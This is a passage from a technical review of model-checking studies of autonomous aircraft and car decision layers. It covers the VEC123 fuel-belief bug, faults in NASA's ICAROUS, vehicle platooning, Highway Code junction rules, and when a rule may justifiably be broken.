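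Compliance is lower than accuracy (87% against 95%), probably because a run can contain several approaching objects and missing one breaks the rule for the whole run. The probability of missing none is 0.95², or about 0.90, with two objects and 0.95³, or about 0.86, with three. A result of 0.867 would therefore fit runs that typically contain two or three. If so, the figure depends on how many encounters the model generates and is weak evidence about compliance in real airspace.

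Webster and colleagues suggest that regulators could use such results, since certification often involves numerical limits, such as the requirement that a single failure with potentially catastrophic consequences occur no more than once in 10⁹ flying hours. But the PRISM result is a probability per run. Converting it into a rate per flying hour would require knowing how often aircraft meet head-on, and comparing it with the limit would also require knowing how often a missed turn ends in a collision. The model also omits false alarms, which the researchers considered less of a problem for this rule.

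(The technical report describes a slightly earlier BDI agent, with 36 plans, and prints the taxiing formula with a stray "not", so that the agent may taxi only if it does *not* believe it has clearance. The conference paper has the correct formula, so this is almost certainly a misprint.)

### The virtual aircraft VEC123

The next step was to connect the Executive to a flight simulator. In *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues describe an intermediate version from 2012 with 23 plans and eight flight phases. When an intruder appears, this version stores its current phase, switches to emergency avoidance, and restores the stored phase once the alert ends.

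The 2014 study by Webster and colleagues uses a larger Executive, which controls a virtual aircraft with the registration VEC123, after the Virtual Engineering Centre where they developed it. A mission has eleven phases: waiting at the ramp, taxiing, holding before the runway, lining up, being ready for take-off, taking off, cruising, emergency avoidance, approach, landing, and taxiing to the destination ramp. The Executive gets its information by asking seven subsystems in turn:

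- air traffic control, for clearances and instructions
- the detect-and-avoid sensor, for nearby aircraft
- the environment subsystem, for weather, closed airspace and other notices
- the fuel subsystem
- the navigation subsystem, for the aircraft's position
- the Planner, for routes
- the vehicle subsystem, for the health of the aircraft and its flight phase.

This polling prevents the subsystems from flooding the Executive with messages, but it also causes a delay, because the Executive receives data about an intruder only when it next polls the sensor. For most of the checks, Webster and colleagues assumed that the sensors are always accurate. They also assumed that a remote pilot could take control at any time, though the model does not include the pilot.

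They list 23 properties, some from the Rules of the Air and the others from interviews with experts about airmanship, the good practice expected of a competent pilot beyond the written rules.

| Source | Properties | Subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules of the Air | 8 | avoiding collisions (3), clearance from air traffic control (1), the 500-feet rule (2), staying 1,000 feet above obstacles in towns (1), checking the weather before flight (1) |
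| Airmanship | 15 | polling each subsystem (7), checking fuel before taxi, cruise and approach (3), diverting around closed airspace (2), pursuing the mission and dropping it when complete (2), deleting old fuel levels (1) |

The airmanship properties are harder to assess than the others, because Webster and colleagues don't say how many experts they interviewed or how they turned the answers into requirements. They describe the list as a representative sample, not an exhaustive one. The last item is really a programming requirement, but their total of fifteen airmanship requirements is correct only if that item is included.

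One of the experts' requirements is that the commander must pay attention to instructions from air traffic control. The formula is:

□◇B polled(atc)

The formula means that at every point in the run, the agent believes, either then or later, that it has polled air traffic control. This shows that the agent never stops polling for good, but only because the agent keeps deleting the belief. If it stored "polled" once and never removed it, the formula would be true even if the agent never polled again. An agent that polled forever but ignored every instruction would also satisfy the formula.

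That weakness may have affected the property for the detect-and-avoid sensor. The Executive polls this sensor only while cruising or avoiding another aircraft, but the printed formula requires any aircraft that has ever cruised to believe, again and again for ever, that it has polled the sensor. On a flight that lands, this can be true only if the last "polled" belief stays in the database. Webster and colleagues list the property as passed, so either the belief stayed or AJPF checked a slightly different formula.

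The fuel-check properties have another shape. With shortened names, the one for taxiing is:

□(A enactTaxiRoute ⇒ B fuelLevel(M))

Whenever the agent has just told the Planner to carry out a taxi route, it has a belief about its fuel level, M. The formula allows M to be any number, so an agent that believed its tanks were almost empty would satisfy it. This matches the requirement, which is only that the commander should check the fuel. A separate requirement would have to specify how much fuel is enough. Webster and colleagues also have to assume that the fuel sensor doesn't report old levels.

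Two of the other airmanship properties concern the mission. The agent must keep the goal of completing its mission until it believes the mission is complete, and must eventually drop the goal after that. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the first property is strict, because the agent may not give up even if it decides the mission is impossible. A human pilot who could never abandon a flight would show poor airmanship, so a real aircraft would need a different property.

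### The leftover fuel level

Webster and colleagues tried VEC123 in the flight simulator before they ran the properties through AJPF. Most of the properties passed and some failed. They describe one of the failures in detail:

□(B fuel(level, L, N) ⇒ ◇¬B fuel(level, L, N))

Here L is a fuel level and N is the number of the message that reported it. An agent that has such a belief must eventually delete it. Otherwise the next report will leave the agent with two beliefs about its fuel, and it could use the wrong one to approve a route it doesn't have enough fuel to fly.

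AJPF reported a violation after 5 minutes and 41 seconds. The error message gave little detail, so the researchers repeated the check in a slower mode that prints the agent's whole state at each stage. In the failing state, the agent's location and destination were both Sumburgh airport and its flight phase was "waiting at ramp", so the mission was over. But the agent still had the belief fuel(level, 200, 2), meaning that the second fuel message had reported 200 litres.

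The researchers first suspected the plans for approach and landing, where the agent checks its fuel for the last time. But those plans were correct. One requests the fuel level after landing, and another deletes it after sending it to the Planner. They then went through the rest of the program and found that the agent received a fuel level at three points: before taxiing out, before the approach, and before taxiing in. It later deleted each of these levels except the one it received before taxiing out.

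They repaired the program by adding a single deed, −fuel(level, F, N), to a plan that the agent uses at the ramp before departure. AJPF then confirmed the property in 1 hour, 58 minutes and 46 seconds, covering 365 new states. This second check took much longer because AJPF had to explore every branch. 365 states is very few for a model checker, but most of the checker's work is running the agent's Java code, with more than four million instructions for each new state.

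It is slightly puzzling that the leftover belief in the trace came from the second fuel message, although the missing deletion belonged to the first. Presumably a later plan found two fuel beliefs and deleted the older one. In the landing plans that Webster and colleagues printed, the agent deletes the fuel level it has just sent to the Planner. If the later plan was written the same way, it would have sent the Planner the old figure, which the property was meant to rule out.

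The flight simulations had missed the bug because VEC123 always carried enough fuel, so using the wrong level made no difference to the flight. Webster and colleagues suggest that a simulation might have revealed it if the aircraft had been near Sumburgh without enough fuel to approach and land.

AJPF found the bug because the property referred to the agent's beliefs, while the simulations showed only how the aircraft flew. The discovery seems not to have needed exhaustive search. According to its statistics, AJPF had visited 28 new states without backtracking, so it found the bug on the first run it tried. A simulator that recorded the agent's beliefs and checked them against the same formula would probably have found the bug too. Exhaustive search was more important after the repair, when the researchers needed to know that no other branch left a fuel belief behind.

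The property also doesn't quite exclude the hazard, which comes from having two fuel beliefs at once. It only requires the agent to delete each belief eventually, so a program that kept every fuel level until the end of the flight and then deleted them all would pass. A formula requiring that the agent never have two fuel beliefs with different message numbers would be closer to what the researchers wanted.

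### Will the mission succeed?

A decision layer can follow every rule and still perform poorly. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (Hoffmann, Ireland and colleagues, 2016) studies a drone that searches an arena for objects and carries them to a deposit site. The drone may drop an object on the way, run low on battery, develop a fault that forces an emergency landing, or run out of time. In each situation, the decision layer gives every available action a weight and chooses the action with the largest weight. During a search, for example, the drone continues searching if its battery is above a threshold and otherwise returns to base.

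PRISM can't simulate flight, so the researchers first simulated individual actions, such as positioning the drone above an object, to measure how long they take. They then entered these times into the PRISM model as whole numbers, rounded both down and up. PRISM analysed both possibilities, so each result is a range.

With three objects and a limit of 900 seconds, the model had about 116 million states. PRISM built it in 488 seconds and checked each property in 298 to 813 seconds, whereas simulating the same mission 10,000 times took more than two weeks. The probability of success was between 0.68 and 0.76. The drone missed some of the objects with a probability between 0.18 and 0.26, made an emergency landing with a probability of about 0.06, and almost never ran out of time.

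PRISM handled over 100 million states in minutes while AJPF needed two hours for 365, but the two tools do different work for each state. A state in the PRISM model consists of a few numbers, such as the drone's position, battery charge and elapsed time, whereas AJPF has to run the agent program itself to get from one state to the next. Hoffmann and colleagues checked only an abstract model with PRISM, and had not yet proved that its results carry over to their simulation or to a real drone. They also did not check any aviation rules. Their method would help a designer choose between two lawful decision layers, since it is easy to swap in different weights and compare the results.

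### Errors in NASA's ICAROUS software

The Liverpool researchers wrote their agents with model checking in mind. NASA's ICAROUS (Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operations of Unmanned Systems) is a larger prototype that runs on board unmanned aircraft and in simulations of urban air traffic. Its functions include keeping an aircraft away from other traffic and out of forbidden areas. *Verification driven development of ICAROUS* (2017) reports that model checking an earlier formal specification revealed deadlocks and other unwanted behaviour, and helped the developers improve the design and source code.

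In 2024 Humphrey and Muñoz used SPIN to investigate a fault that the developers of ICAROUS already knew about, in *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*. The decision layer of ICAROUS, called Cognition, consists of handlers for tasks such as take-off and landing. Each handler has a priority and a trigger, which is a true-or-false condition. Cognition runs the active handler with the highest priority. This resembles a BDI agent choosing a plan, although Cognition has no explicit beliefs or goals. The fault was that the handler that should start the aircraft on its flight plan after take-off never ran by itself, so the developers had added code to run it manually.

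Humphrey and Muñoz modelled only the Cognition component, the guidance module, and the simulation framework that drives them. They found three errors with the model, and had to repair each one before the next became visible.

1. After take-off, every trigger stayed false and the model ran in circles for ever. The flight-plan handler was waiting for a variable to take the value "flight", but no part of the code ever set it. The researchers made the take-off handler set it when it finished.
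2. The flight-plan handler now started, but it also finished at once and started again, so it set the same flight plan over and over. They changed it so that it set the plan once and then stayed active.
3. When the landing handler took over, Cognition marked the flight-plan handler as done without running its "terminate" step, which should have recorded that the flight plan was no longer active. They changed Cognition so that it ran this step first.

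In all three cases the researchers noticed the strange behaviour in a simulation of the model. They then wrote a formula for what should have happened, and SPIN produced a counterexample. As with VEC123's fuel level, exhaustive search was more useful for explaining the errors and confirming the repairs than for discovering the errors.

The final model satisfied all the properties in the study. When Humphrey and Muñoz put the changes into an experimental version of the real code, it passed 43 of its 44 integration tests. The failed test was one of nine involving the Traffic Monitor, the component that predicts conflicts with other aircraft. They had left this component out of the model, and their proof about three other components did not carry over to the whole system.

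Humphrey and Muñoz also ran into state explosion. They wanted to check that the aircraft reaches all its waypoints in the right order, but SPIN could not finish, even with more memory, so they checked only the last two waypoints. They were working with the easier version of ICAROUS, because only one component runs at a time in the simulation framework. In the onboard version, components run in parallel and their messages can arrive in different orders. SPIN suits that kind of problem well, but they left that version for future work.

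None of the properties checked in the study is a rule of the air. The study shows that model checking can find faults in the decision layer of working aircraft software, but not that the software complies with those rules.

### Drone studies from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still recommend checking BDI agents with AJPF. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) proposes a BDI agent for the high-level decisions of robots in dangerous places, partly because AJPF can check the code the agent will actually run. It also suggests translating the properties back into ordinary language so that people without training in logic can judge whether they match the requirements, which would have helped with several of the formulas above.

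*Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) tests BDI agents in simulation instead of searching every run. The agents control a leader drone that flies in a circle and followers that join its formation. *Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled By Epistemic Process Calculus* (2025) uses model checking on a model of three military drones that attack one target under ground control. The properties it checks concern coordination between the drones, not aviation rules.

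*The Constitutional Controller* (2025) applies its rules during the flight. The drone chooses where and how fast to fly using a probabilistic logic program that contains requirements such as avoiding no-fly zones, keeping a distance from certain areas and slowing down over others. This removes the need to prove in advance that a separate decision program obeys the rules, but the rules must still be correct.

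*AeroEval* (2026) checks drone missions that an AI system has programmed. It combines conventional software checks with language models that compare the program, and the path the drone followed, with the user's request. When these validators find a problem, the AI system has to rewrite the program. They can judge whether a mission matches a loosely worded request, which AJPF cannot do. But they assess a particular program and the runs they are shown, so their approval is not a proof about every possible run.

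### From the simulator to the air

None of the model-checking studies describes a real aircraft flying with a decision layer that had passed its checks. VEC123 flew only in a simulator, Hoffmann and colleagues' drone was a set of computer models, and Humphrey and Muñoz tested their repairs on simulated flights. In 2011 Webster and colleagues suggested obtaining the source code of an unmanned aircraft already in service and building a model from it. The ICAROUS study came closest to this, but it used a prototype and left out the rules of the air.

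The Liverpool studies showed that AJPF can check a decision layer of a few dozen plans against formulas based on aviation rules, assuming the sensors, the Planner and the flight controls work. Two hours for a property is slow, but a manufacturer could easily wait that long. If all 23 properties took two hours each, one computer would finish in about two days.

Coverage is a bigger problem. Webster and colleagues call their 2014 subset of the Rules of the Air more representative and significant than the 2011 one, but it still has only seven passages. Covering the rest would take more formulas and also more plans, because the Executive can't follow a rule about a situation it can't recognise. In 2011 the researchers expected checking times to grow as they added functions, but said they couldn't estimate by how much without a more complete model.

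## The road vehicle studies and what they proved

Researchers can call a driverless car "verified" when they have shown that its decision layer follows a procedure its designers wrote, or when they have shown that it follows the traffic rules that apply to every driver. The first result is useful, but a car that follows its designers' procedure can still break the law. The Liverpool researchers and their collaborators have published an example of the first kind in a 2017 study of vehicles travelling in convoy, and of the second in a 2021 study of road junctions.

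### Joining and leaving a platoon

A platoon is a line of vehicles that travel together with set gaps between them. A professional driver controls the first vehicle, and the others follow automatically and exchange messages. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning*, wrote a Gwendolen agent that negotiates with the leader when a vehicle wants to join or leave. To join in front of a vehicle X, a newcomer goes through these steps:

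1. It asks the leader for a place.
2. If the platoon has room and nobody else is joining or leaving, the leader tells X to drop back. Once X has done so, the leader sends the newcomer an agreement.
3. A human driver steers the newcomer into the lane.
4. The agent switches on automatic speed control and closes up on the vehicle in front.
5. When it is close enough, the agent switches on automatic steering and reports to the leader, which tells X to close the gap.

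To leave, a vehicle asks the leader for authorisation, waits for it, drops back from the vehicle in front, and returns control of speed and steering to its driver, who changes lane.

Kamali and colleagues set three requirements for joining a platoon. The vehicle must not start changing lane without the leader's agreement, must be in the correct lane before automatic control begins, and must be close to the vehicle in front before automatic steering begins. They set two more for leaving. Except in an emergency, the vehicle must have authorisation and must keep automatic control until it has opened the gap fully.

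The researchers based these requirements on earlier platooning projects, and none of them is a traffic rule. This makes them much easier to formalise than the Highway Code. "Agreement", for example, is a particular message in the protocol, so nobody has to interpret it. A human still has to judge whether the lane change is lawful.

### Two model checkers and a theorem

Kamali and colleagues used AJPF, which can examine an agent's beliefs, to check the code of a single vehicle. AJPF can't measure time and is too slow to check a whole platoon, so they used UPPAAL for both. UPPAAL can't run a Gwendolen program, so they gave it a timed model of the leader and three followers.

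With shortened names, the first joining requirement for AJPF is:

□(G join ⇒ (¬A changeLane W B agreement))

The operator W, "unless", is a weaker "until". The agent must not change lane before it has an agreement, but the agreement need not ever arrive. Kamali and colleagues also give a simpler version:

□(G join ∧ ¬B agreement) ⇒ □¬A changeLane

Under the simpler formula, an agent that wants to join throughout the run and never receives an agreement must never change lane. If a faulty agent changes lane and receives the agreement a second later, the formula is true of that run because the agreement did arrive. The checker can still catch the fault if the environment model has another run that begins the same way but in which no agreement comes. Since the researchers assumed reliable communication, such a run would presumably need a leader that sometimes refuses or never replies.

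Their formula for leaving has a similar weakness. Under it, an agent that never receives a leaving agreement must never switch off automatic speed control. This covers the requirement about the gap only if the leader sends the agreement after the vehicle reports that it has dropped back, as Kamali and colleagues say it does. But in their written procedure, the agreement comes before the vehicle drops back. An agent could then switch off automatic control as soon as it received the agreement, without opening the gap, and still satisfy the formula.

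In the AJPF checks, the researchers allowed only inputs that they considered realistic, because the random perceptions used in the aircraft studies would have produced too many combinations. They report that the agent verification took around 20 minutes, but in their conclusion they mention 12 hours for some properties.

UPPAAL took less than three seconds to check the properties. One property was that whenever a vehicle has an agreement to join, the vehicle behind its new place has already dropped back. Another was that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds. That range doesn't match the paper's times for the individual steps, which are 15 to 25 seconds for the lane change, 5 to 15 for closing up, and 5 to 15 each for opening and closing the gap, a total of 30 to 70 seconds. If opening and closing the gap took 15 to 25 seconds each, the total would be exactly 50 to 90, and the paper's range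 for leaving, 30 to 50 seconds, would also be right. So the printed time for changing the gap is probably wrong.

To build the timed model, the researchers used AJPF to generate a 1,396-state model of the agent's behaviour. They reduced it to 34 states by deleting the agent's internal beliefs and intentions and merging states that then looked the same. They adapted the result by hand for UPPAAL and added the time limits.

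They then outlined a proof that the two sets of results can be combined. If each agent satisfies its own properties in an environment without time limits, and the timed platoon satisfies the timing properties with the simplified agents, then the complete platoon satisfies both. The agent properties carry over because removing time limits can only add possible runs, so a property that holds in every run without the limits also holds in every run with them. The timing properties carry over because they assume that an agent decides instantly, so its beliefs don't affect the timing. The theorem doesn't cover properties that combine beliefs and timing, such as "within five seconds the vehicle believes it has an agreement".

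### A lane change that always succeeded

The theorem depends on an environment model that includes everything the real vehicle might do, but in the first model every lane change the agent requested succeeded. The agent had no plans for a failed lane change, and AJPF couldn't detect this because the failure never occurred in the model. The researchers found the omission when they ran the agent in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and then corrected both the model and the agent. The opposite had happened with VEC123's leftover fuel level, a bug that AJPF found after the simulations had missed it.

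Kamali and colleagues went further than any of the aircraft studies by using the agent code they had checked to control physical vehicles. These were Jaguar rovers, which are outdoor robots, not cars. The team gives no figures for the rover tests, however, and was still moving the software to a full-size vehicle.

The agent was already close to the limit of what AJPF could verify. The researchers wanted to add two procedures for delayed messages, one to keep the platoon safe during a short delay and one to dissolve it after a long one. With these included, AJPF could not verify any property. This is a serious gap. The proofs assume reliable communication on the grounds that a platoon dissolves when communication fails, but the verified agent has no procedure for dissolving it.

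Alves and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which Al-Nuaimi, Qu and Veres checked a BDI agent that drives around a car park. The agent has twelve rules for planning, navigation, detecting objects and avoiding obstacles. The researchers used MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems, to check seven properties of stability and consistency, and simulated the car separately. They examined whether the car's decisions were sound, but not whether they were lawful.

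Alves, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, propose four properties for a driverless taxi that can return control to a human. They based the design on British guidance for trials, which required a test operator who could take over. Under one property, the taxi must brake if it can't avoid an obstacle and the human isn't ready. Under another, it must slow down if the surroundings are dangerous, for example because of ice, and the human isn't ready. Both situations can arise at once, and the agent then brakes because that plan comes first in the program. The two properties can't both hold in that case, because AJPF's action operator refers only to the last action, which can't be both "brake" and "slow down". The designers can fix this by changing their own rule, but they couldn't change a rule in the Highway Code.

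### Three junction rules on nine squares

The 2021 study by Alves and colleagues used public rules, numbers 170 to 172 of the Highway Code, which cover looking and giving way, stop signs, and give-way lines. They chose junctions partly because American figures showed that 24% of the vehicles in crashes had just been turning or crossing at an intersection. They compared their study with five others on autonomous cars, and none of the six covered more than three traffic rules.

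Alves and colleagues call the junction a 9 × 9 grid, but they describe nine squares in three rows of three. One car starts in a corner, moves to the edge of the junction, and enters the central square. Other road users stand on squares that the car might enter or on squares that it can't. The environment model randomly sets which sign the car finds, whether somebody is in the way, and whether there is a safe gap. The agent checks the sign, looks for road users, waits if it has to, checks for a gap, and enters.

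The car has no speed, which matters most for stop signs. The printed program's plan for a stop sign contains no command to stop. When the agent perceives the sign, it adds the belief "stopped" and sets the goal of entering under rules 170 and 171. In the plan for a give-way sign, it adds the beliefs "given way" and "stopped" before looking for traffic. This does no harm on a grid, where a car that isn't moving to another square is standing still. On a real road, another component would have to stop the car and confirm that it had stopped, or the belief would be false.

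### What the thirty checks cover

All 18 UPPAAL properties passed. Nine of them are really three properties, each repeated for one, two and three road users. The most important of these is:

A□(crossing ⇒ ¬entered)

Here A means "on every run", so the formula is true if the car is never in the junction while a road user is crossing. This can hold only if no road user in the model starts to cross while the car is there. Real pedestrians sometimes do, and the formula would then be false even if the car had entered properly. The result therefore shows that the car doesn't enter when somebody is already crossing, but not that it copes with a person who steps out in front of it.

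Another of the repeated properties couldn't have failed. It states that when the car is looking, a road user is either crossing or away from the junction, and those are the only states a road user can have in the model as Alves and colleagues describe it.

The 12 AJPF properties also passed. One of the more informative is:

□(A enter ⇒ ¬B busyJunction)

The agent must not enter while it believes the junction is busy. When it sees somebody in the way, it adds the belief busyJunction itself, and a later plan has to delete that belief once the road is clear. If the programmer had forgotten the deletion, the agent would have entered with an outdated belief, much like VEC123's old fuel level, and AJPF would have reported the violation.

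By contrast, the property that requires a safe gap nearly copies the program. Only two of the printed plans contain the command to enter, and both are triggered by news of a gap and have "no road user" in their guards. Checking the property confirms that the programmer put the conditions in the right place, which is useful but unsurprising. Another property starts with the car at square (1,0), but the description of the grid puts the waiting car at (0,1). If the description is right, that condition is never met and the property is vacuously true, though the coordinates may simply be swapped.

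| | UPPAAL | AJPF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it checked | a timed model of the car and junction | the Gwendolen program |
| Properties | 18 | 12 |
| Road users | up to three | three, one of them in the way |
| Time per property | up to 0.01 seconds | 6 to 10 seconds |
| Most memory used | about 49 MB | 899 MB |

AJPF explored 703 new states for each property and executed around 50,000 Java instructions per state, so checking this agent took far less computation than checking VEC123. Alves and colleagues tested three arrangements of road users in simulation, but their AJPF results cover only the second. All the AJPF properties about road users refer to the same square.

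Alves and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't include the car's speed or trajectory, collision avoidance, or a second autonomous vehicle, and that they chose the time limits in the UPPAAL model themselves. Unlike in the platooning study, no theorem connects the two levels of checking. A table matches the parts of the UPPAAL model to the parts of the program, but the clocks have no counterpart in the program, so a proof that the modelled car waits no longer than five time units doesn't apply to the agent. They see the loose connection as an advantage because a designer can implement the same UPPAAL model in another programming language.

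Another advantage is that the agent's goals are named after the rules they apply. One refers to rules 170 and 171 and another to rules 170 and 172, so the record of a run shows which rules the agent was applying. After an accident, an investigator could use this record to find out whether the program was wrong or the rule itself needed changing.

### When the rule changes

Alves and colleagues used a version of rule 170 under which drivers had to give way to pedestrians who had started to cross a road the driver was turning into. The British government revised the Highway Code in January 2022, and the revised rule also asks drivers to give way to pedestrians who are waiting to cross and applies to both the road the driver is leaving and the one being entered.

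All 30 results are still mathematically correct, but they concern the old rule. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb would most naturally stand on a square the car can't enter, so the agent would find nobody in the way and drive on. In UPPAAL, the pedestrian would count as "away". No property would fail, because neither model can represent the person whom the new duty protects. The printed plans also don't mention which way the car will turn, although the duty depends on it in both versions of the rule.

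The easiest repair would be to change what counts as a road user in the way, without changing the program. If the perception system also reported waiting pedestrians, the existing checks would apply to them. But it would then have to distinguish someone waiting to cross from someone waiting for a bus. The car might also wait forever for a pedestrian who was letting it go first. AJPF wouldn't reveal this problem, because Alves and colleagues designed the environment so that the junction eventually becomes free.

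A more thorough repair would add waiting pedestrians as a separate case, with their own plans and properties. Running the checks again would take minutes. Most of the work would be noticing that the rule had changed, finding the formulas that depend on it, and deciding what the new wording requires. Storing each formula with the sentence it came from and its date would help. Otherwise a manufacturer could keep citing a proof of compliance with a rule that no longer exists.

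### Giving the safe gap a size

In the junction study, a safe gap is whatever the environment model reports as one. Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, define it using a logic for positions on the road:

sg(E) ≡ free ∧ ℓ ≥ size(E)

A stretch of road is a safe gap for car E if it is free and its length ℓ is at least the size of the car. A second formula describes where the gap has to be by dividing the road ahead into three adjoining parts: the space E occupies before the junction, some free road, and a safe gap on the junction.

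This is more precise than a single yes/no belief, but it leaves out approaching traffic, which drivers look for. A van approaching at 60 miles per hour leaves the junction free until it arrives. Schwammberger and Alves use a separate formula to compare E's planned path with the space that other road users occupy or plan to use. The car therefore needs data on where the others are going, and cyclists and human drivers don't always signal. The size of the gap also needs more work, because it depends on the road surface, the weather and the car's brakes, as the two researchers note in a later paper.

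Schwammberger and Alves's logic has no pavements, so it can't model a pedestrian walking up to the road. Instead, it represents a pedestrian who is crossing or about to cross as a fixed object, rather like a temporary zebra crossing, and the car has to slow down or stop for it. They made this choice for technical reasons, before the Highway Code was revised, but it fits the new rule 170 better than the old one because the car gives way to pedestrians who are about to cross as well as those already crossing.

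### Towards a Highway Code for machines

The later paper, *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (Alves and Schwammberger, 2022), outlines how to turn the whole Highway Code into a form that vehicles can use. The method starts with a flowchart of each rule. Adding clocks and formulas about positions turns the flowchart into a timed model that UPPAAL can check. The conditions in the model also supply the events and guards for a BDI agent. The researchers did this for rules 170 and 171 but had not yet verified the results.

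They planned to run the models of several rules side by side to look for conflicts, such as one rule requiring cars to stop at a red light while another lets them turn if there is a green arrow. Model checking would be valuable here because it could find faults in the rules before anyone wrote a program to follow them. The paper also shows how easily a formal version of the rules becomes outdated. It appeared in the year of the revision, but its summary of rule 170 mentions only pedestrians who have started to cross.

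In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) keep the rules outside the vehicle's program. They write the rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that software can translate into the logic programming language Prolog. Vehicles in a simulated town query the rules before they act. The town has three roads and two junctions, one with traffic lights and one with stop signs. Its traffic includes autonomous cars, ambulances, and human-driven cars that may react late or break the speed limit.

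This system can express permissions, which linear temporal logic can't. In its rules, "can" means "has permission to", so an ambulance can pass a red light but an ordinary car can't. Simulated cameras, called monitors, record possible violations, and the validator decides whether the vehicle had permission. Violations are excused if the vehicle had permission and punishable otherwise. According to Alves and colleagues, Bhuiyan and colleagues took a related approach to Queensland's overtaking rules, resolving conflicts by giving some rules priority over others.

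The printed rule for red lights shows that rules in Logical English must be written as carefully as rules in LTL. Under this rule, a vehicle commits a possible violation if it has a red light and is not stopped. A car braking normally as it approaches a red light meets both conditions, and because it has no permission to enter the junction, the validator would classify its behaviour as punishable. The rule works only if the monitor excludes cars that haven't reached the stop line, a condition the rule doesn't include.

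Sartor and colleagues report a simulation but no model checking, so their monitors detect violations only in the runs that occur. They also assume that the vehicles' sensors are correct.

Keeping the rules separate would nevertheless make a revision like the one in 2022 easier to manage. Someone could correct one sentence in the rule base, and every vehicle that consulted it would get the new answer. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher proposed a similar arrangement in 2022, the Rules of the Road Advisor, which checks a vehicle's situation and intention against rules written in Prolog. A proof about the vehicle's program would still need rechecking after each change, because a program that behaved correctly with the old answers might have no plan for the new ones.

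## When a good pilot or driver should break a rule

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, call a system reliable if it makes good decisions in all situations. Usually that means following the rules, as when a car stops at a red light. But a car may have to drive briefly on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash, and a decision layer that never allowed this would be less reliable.

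### Defeasible, vague and conflicting rules

The rule that aircraft meeting head-on must turn right is defeasible, meaning that it holds unless something outweighs it. Suppose an oncoming aircraft drops its left wing and begins to turn left. Its left is the other pilot's right, so a pilot who obeyed the rule would turn into its path. The rule clearly applies, but a good pilot turns left.

It is unclear whether a vague rule applies. The Highway Code forbids drivers to cross a solid white line in the middle of the road, but lets them cross it to pass a stationary vehicle if this is necessary and the road is clear. If a van blocks the lane while it lets somebody out, it's hard to say whether it is "stationary" in this sense, or whether passing it is "necessary" if it will leave in a minute. Adding more exceptions wouldn't help, because somebody would still have to decide what the words mean.

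Two rules conflict when both clearly apply and no action obeys both. If two aircraft meet head-on near an aerodrome, one rule requires a right turn and another requires all turns to be to the left. Each rule is clear and works well alone, but the pilot needs to know which has priority.

A single situation can involve more than one of these problems. The pilot who sees the wing drop has a good reason to break the rule, but also has to judge how far a wing must drop before it counts as the start of a turn.

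### Taking the other pilot's intention into account

In 2011 Webster and colleagues extended their aircraft agent to deal with an oncoming aircraft that is turning left. They rewrote the sensor unit so that it reports which way the other aircraft intends to turn as well as the fact that it is approaching. Then they added plans such as this one:

`+!p makeDecision(objectApproaching(intentionTurnLeft), changeHeading) : B normalFlight(X) <- +intention(turnLeft), +!p handleObjAppr(X)`

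The agent uses this plan when an aircraft ahead intends to turn left and the navigation manager has requested a change of heading. It stores the other aircraft's intention as a belief and adopts the goal of dealing with that aircraft. The agent turns left if the other aircraft intends to turn left, and right if the other aircraft intends to turn right or its intention is unknown.

The new agent sometimes breaks the head-on rule, so it can't satisfy the original formula, which required a right turn whenever an object was approaching. The researchers replaced that formula with three, one for each possible report of the other pilot's intention. The one for a right turn is:

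□((B objectIsApproaching ∧ B intention(right)) ⇒ B direction(right))

AJPF confirmed all three, along with the formulas for turning near an aerodrome and for taxiing.

The printed plan adds a belief called intention(turnLeft), while the printed formula refers to intention(right), without "turn". If the plan for a right turn adds intention(turnRight), the formula's condition is never met and the formula is vacuously true. The researchers may have shortened the name in print. Checking □¬B intention(right) would show whether the formula is vacuous, since that check ought to fail if the agent ever holds the belief.

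A bigger worry is that the sensor unit may report the other pilot's intention wrongly, since a gust of wind can also make a wing drop. If it reports a left turn when the other pilot is turning right, as the rule requires, the agent turns left, towards the other aircraft. The two would have passed safely if the agent had followed the rule. Suppose that one oncoming pilot in 100 turns left and the rest turn right, and that the sensor unit confuses left and right in one encounter in 20. An agent that always turns right goes the wrong way in 1% of encounters, but the intention-aware agent goes the wrong way in 5%. The extra information helps only if the sensor unit is wrong less often than other pilots are, or if it reports "unknown" when the signs are unclear. The AJPF checks don't address this, because they take the reported intention as given.

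### Was the rule changed to fit the program?

An obvious objection is that the researchers changed the rule to fit their program. The original formula came from the Rules of the Air, and when the agent stopped satisfying it, they wrote new formulas that the agent did satisfy. Anyone can make a program pass this way, so passing is weak evidence that the program is lawful.

Webster and colleagues reply that the new behaviour doesn't really conflict with the Rules of the Air, because people would expect it of a human pilot. Pilots have to interpret the rules, and airmanship includes disobeying the strict wording when safety requires it. Webster and colleagues argue that a rule of the form "in situation A do B" often has the unwritten condition that the pilot doesn't believe B is likely to cause a serious problem.

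This is a good defence of the left turn, but it doesn't justify rewriting properties in general, because a programmer could describe almost any failure as airmanship. The new formulas also differ from the unwritten condition. They include the other pilot's intention but not the danger of turning right. They also require a left turn where the condition only permits one, so the agent must turn left even if climbing would be safer.

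For a rewritten property to count as evidence, the exception has to come from somewhere other than the program, such as a passage in the law or the judgement of pilots who haven't seen the code. Webster and colleagues themselves say that somebody would need to validate the properties against required standards of behaviour. The exception should also be no wider than its source. A formula that permits the left turn without requiring it might be:

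□((B objectIsApproaching ∧ ¬B direction(right)) ⇒ B intention(left))

Under this formula, the agent may do something other than turn right only if it believes the other aircraft intends to turn left.

It would also help to keep the original formula. Checking the new agent against it should produce a counterexample, which a pilot or regulator can examine to decide whether the departure was justified. If it was, they can add that exception and run the check again to find any other departures. Every exception would then have a recorded reason, and the programmer couldn't quietly add one to hide a bug.

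### Priorities inside the formula

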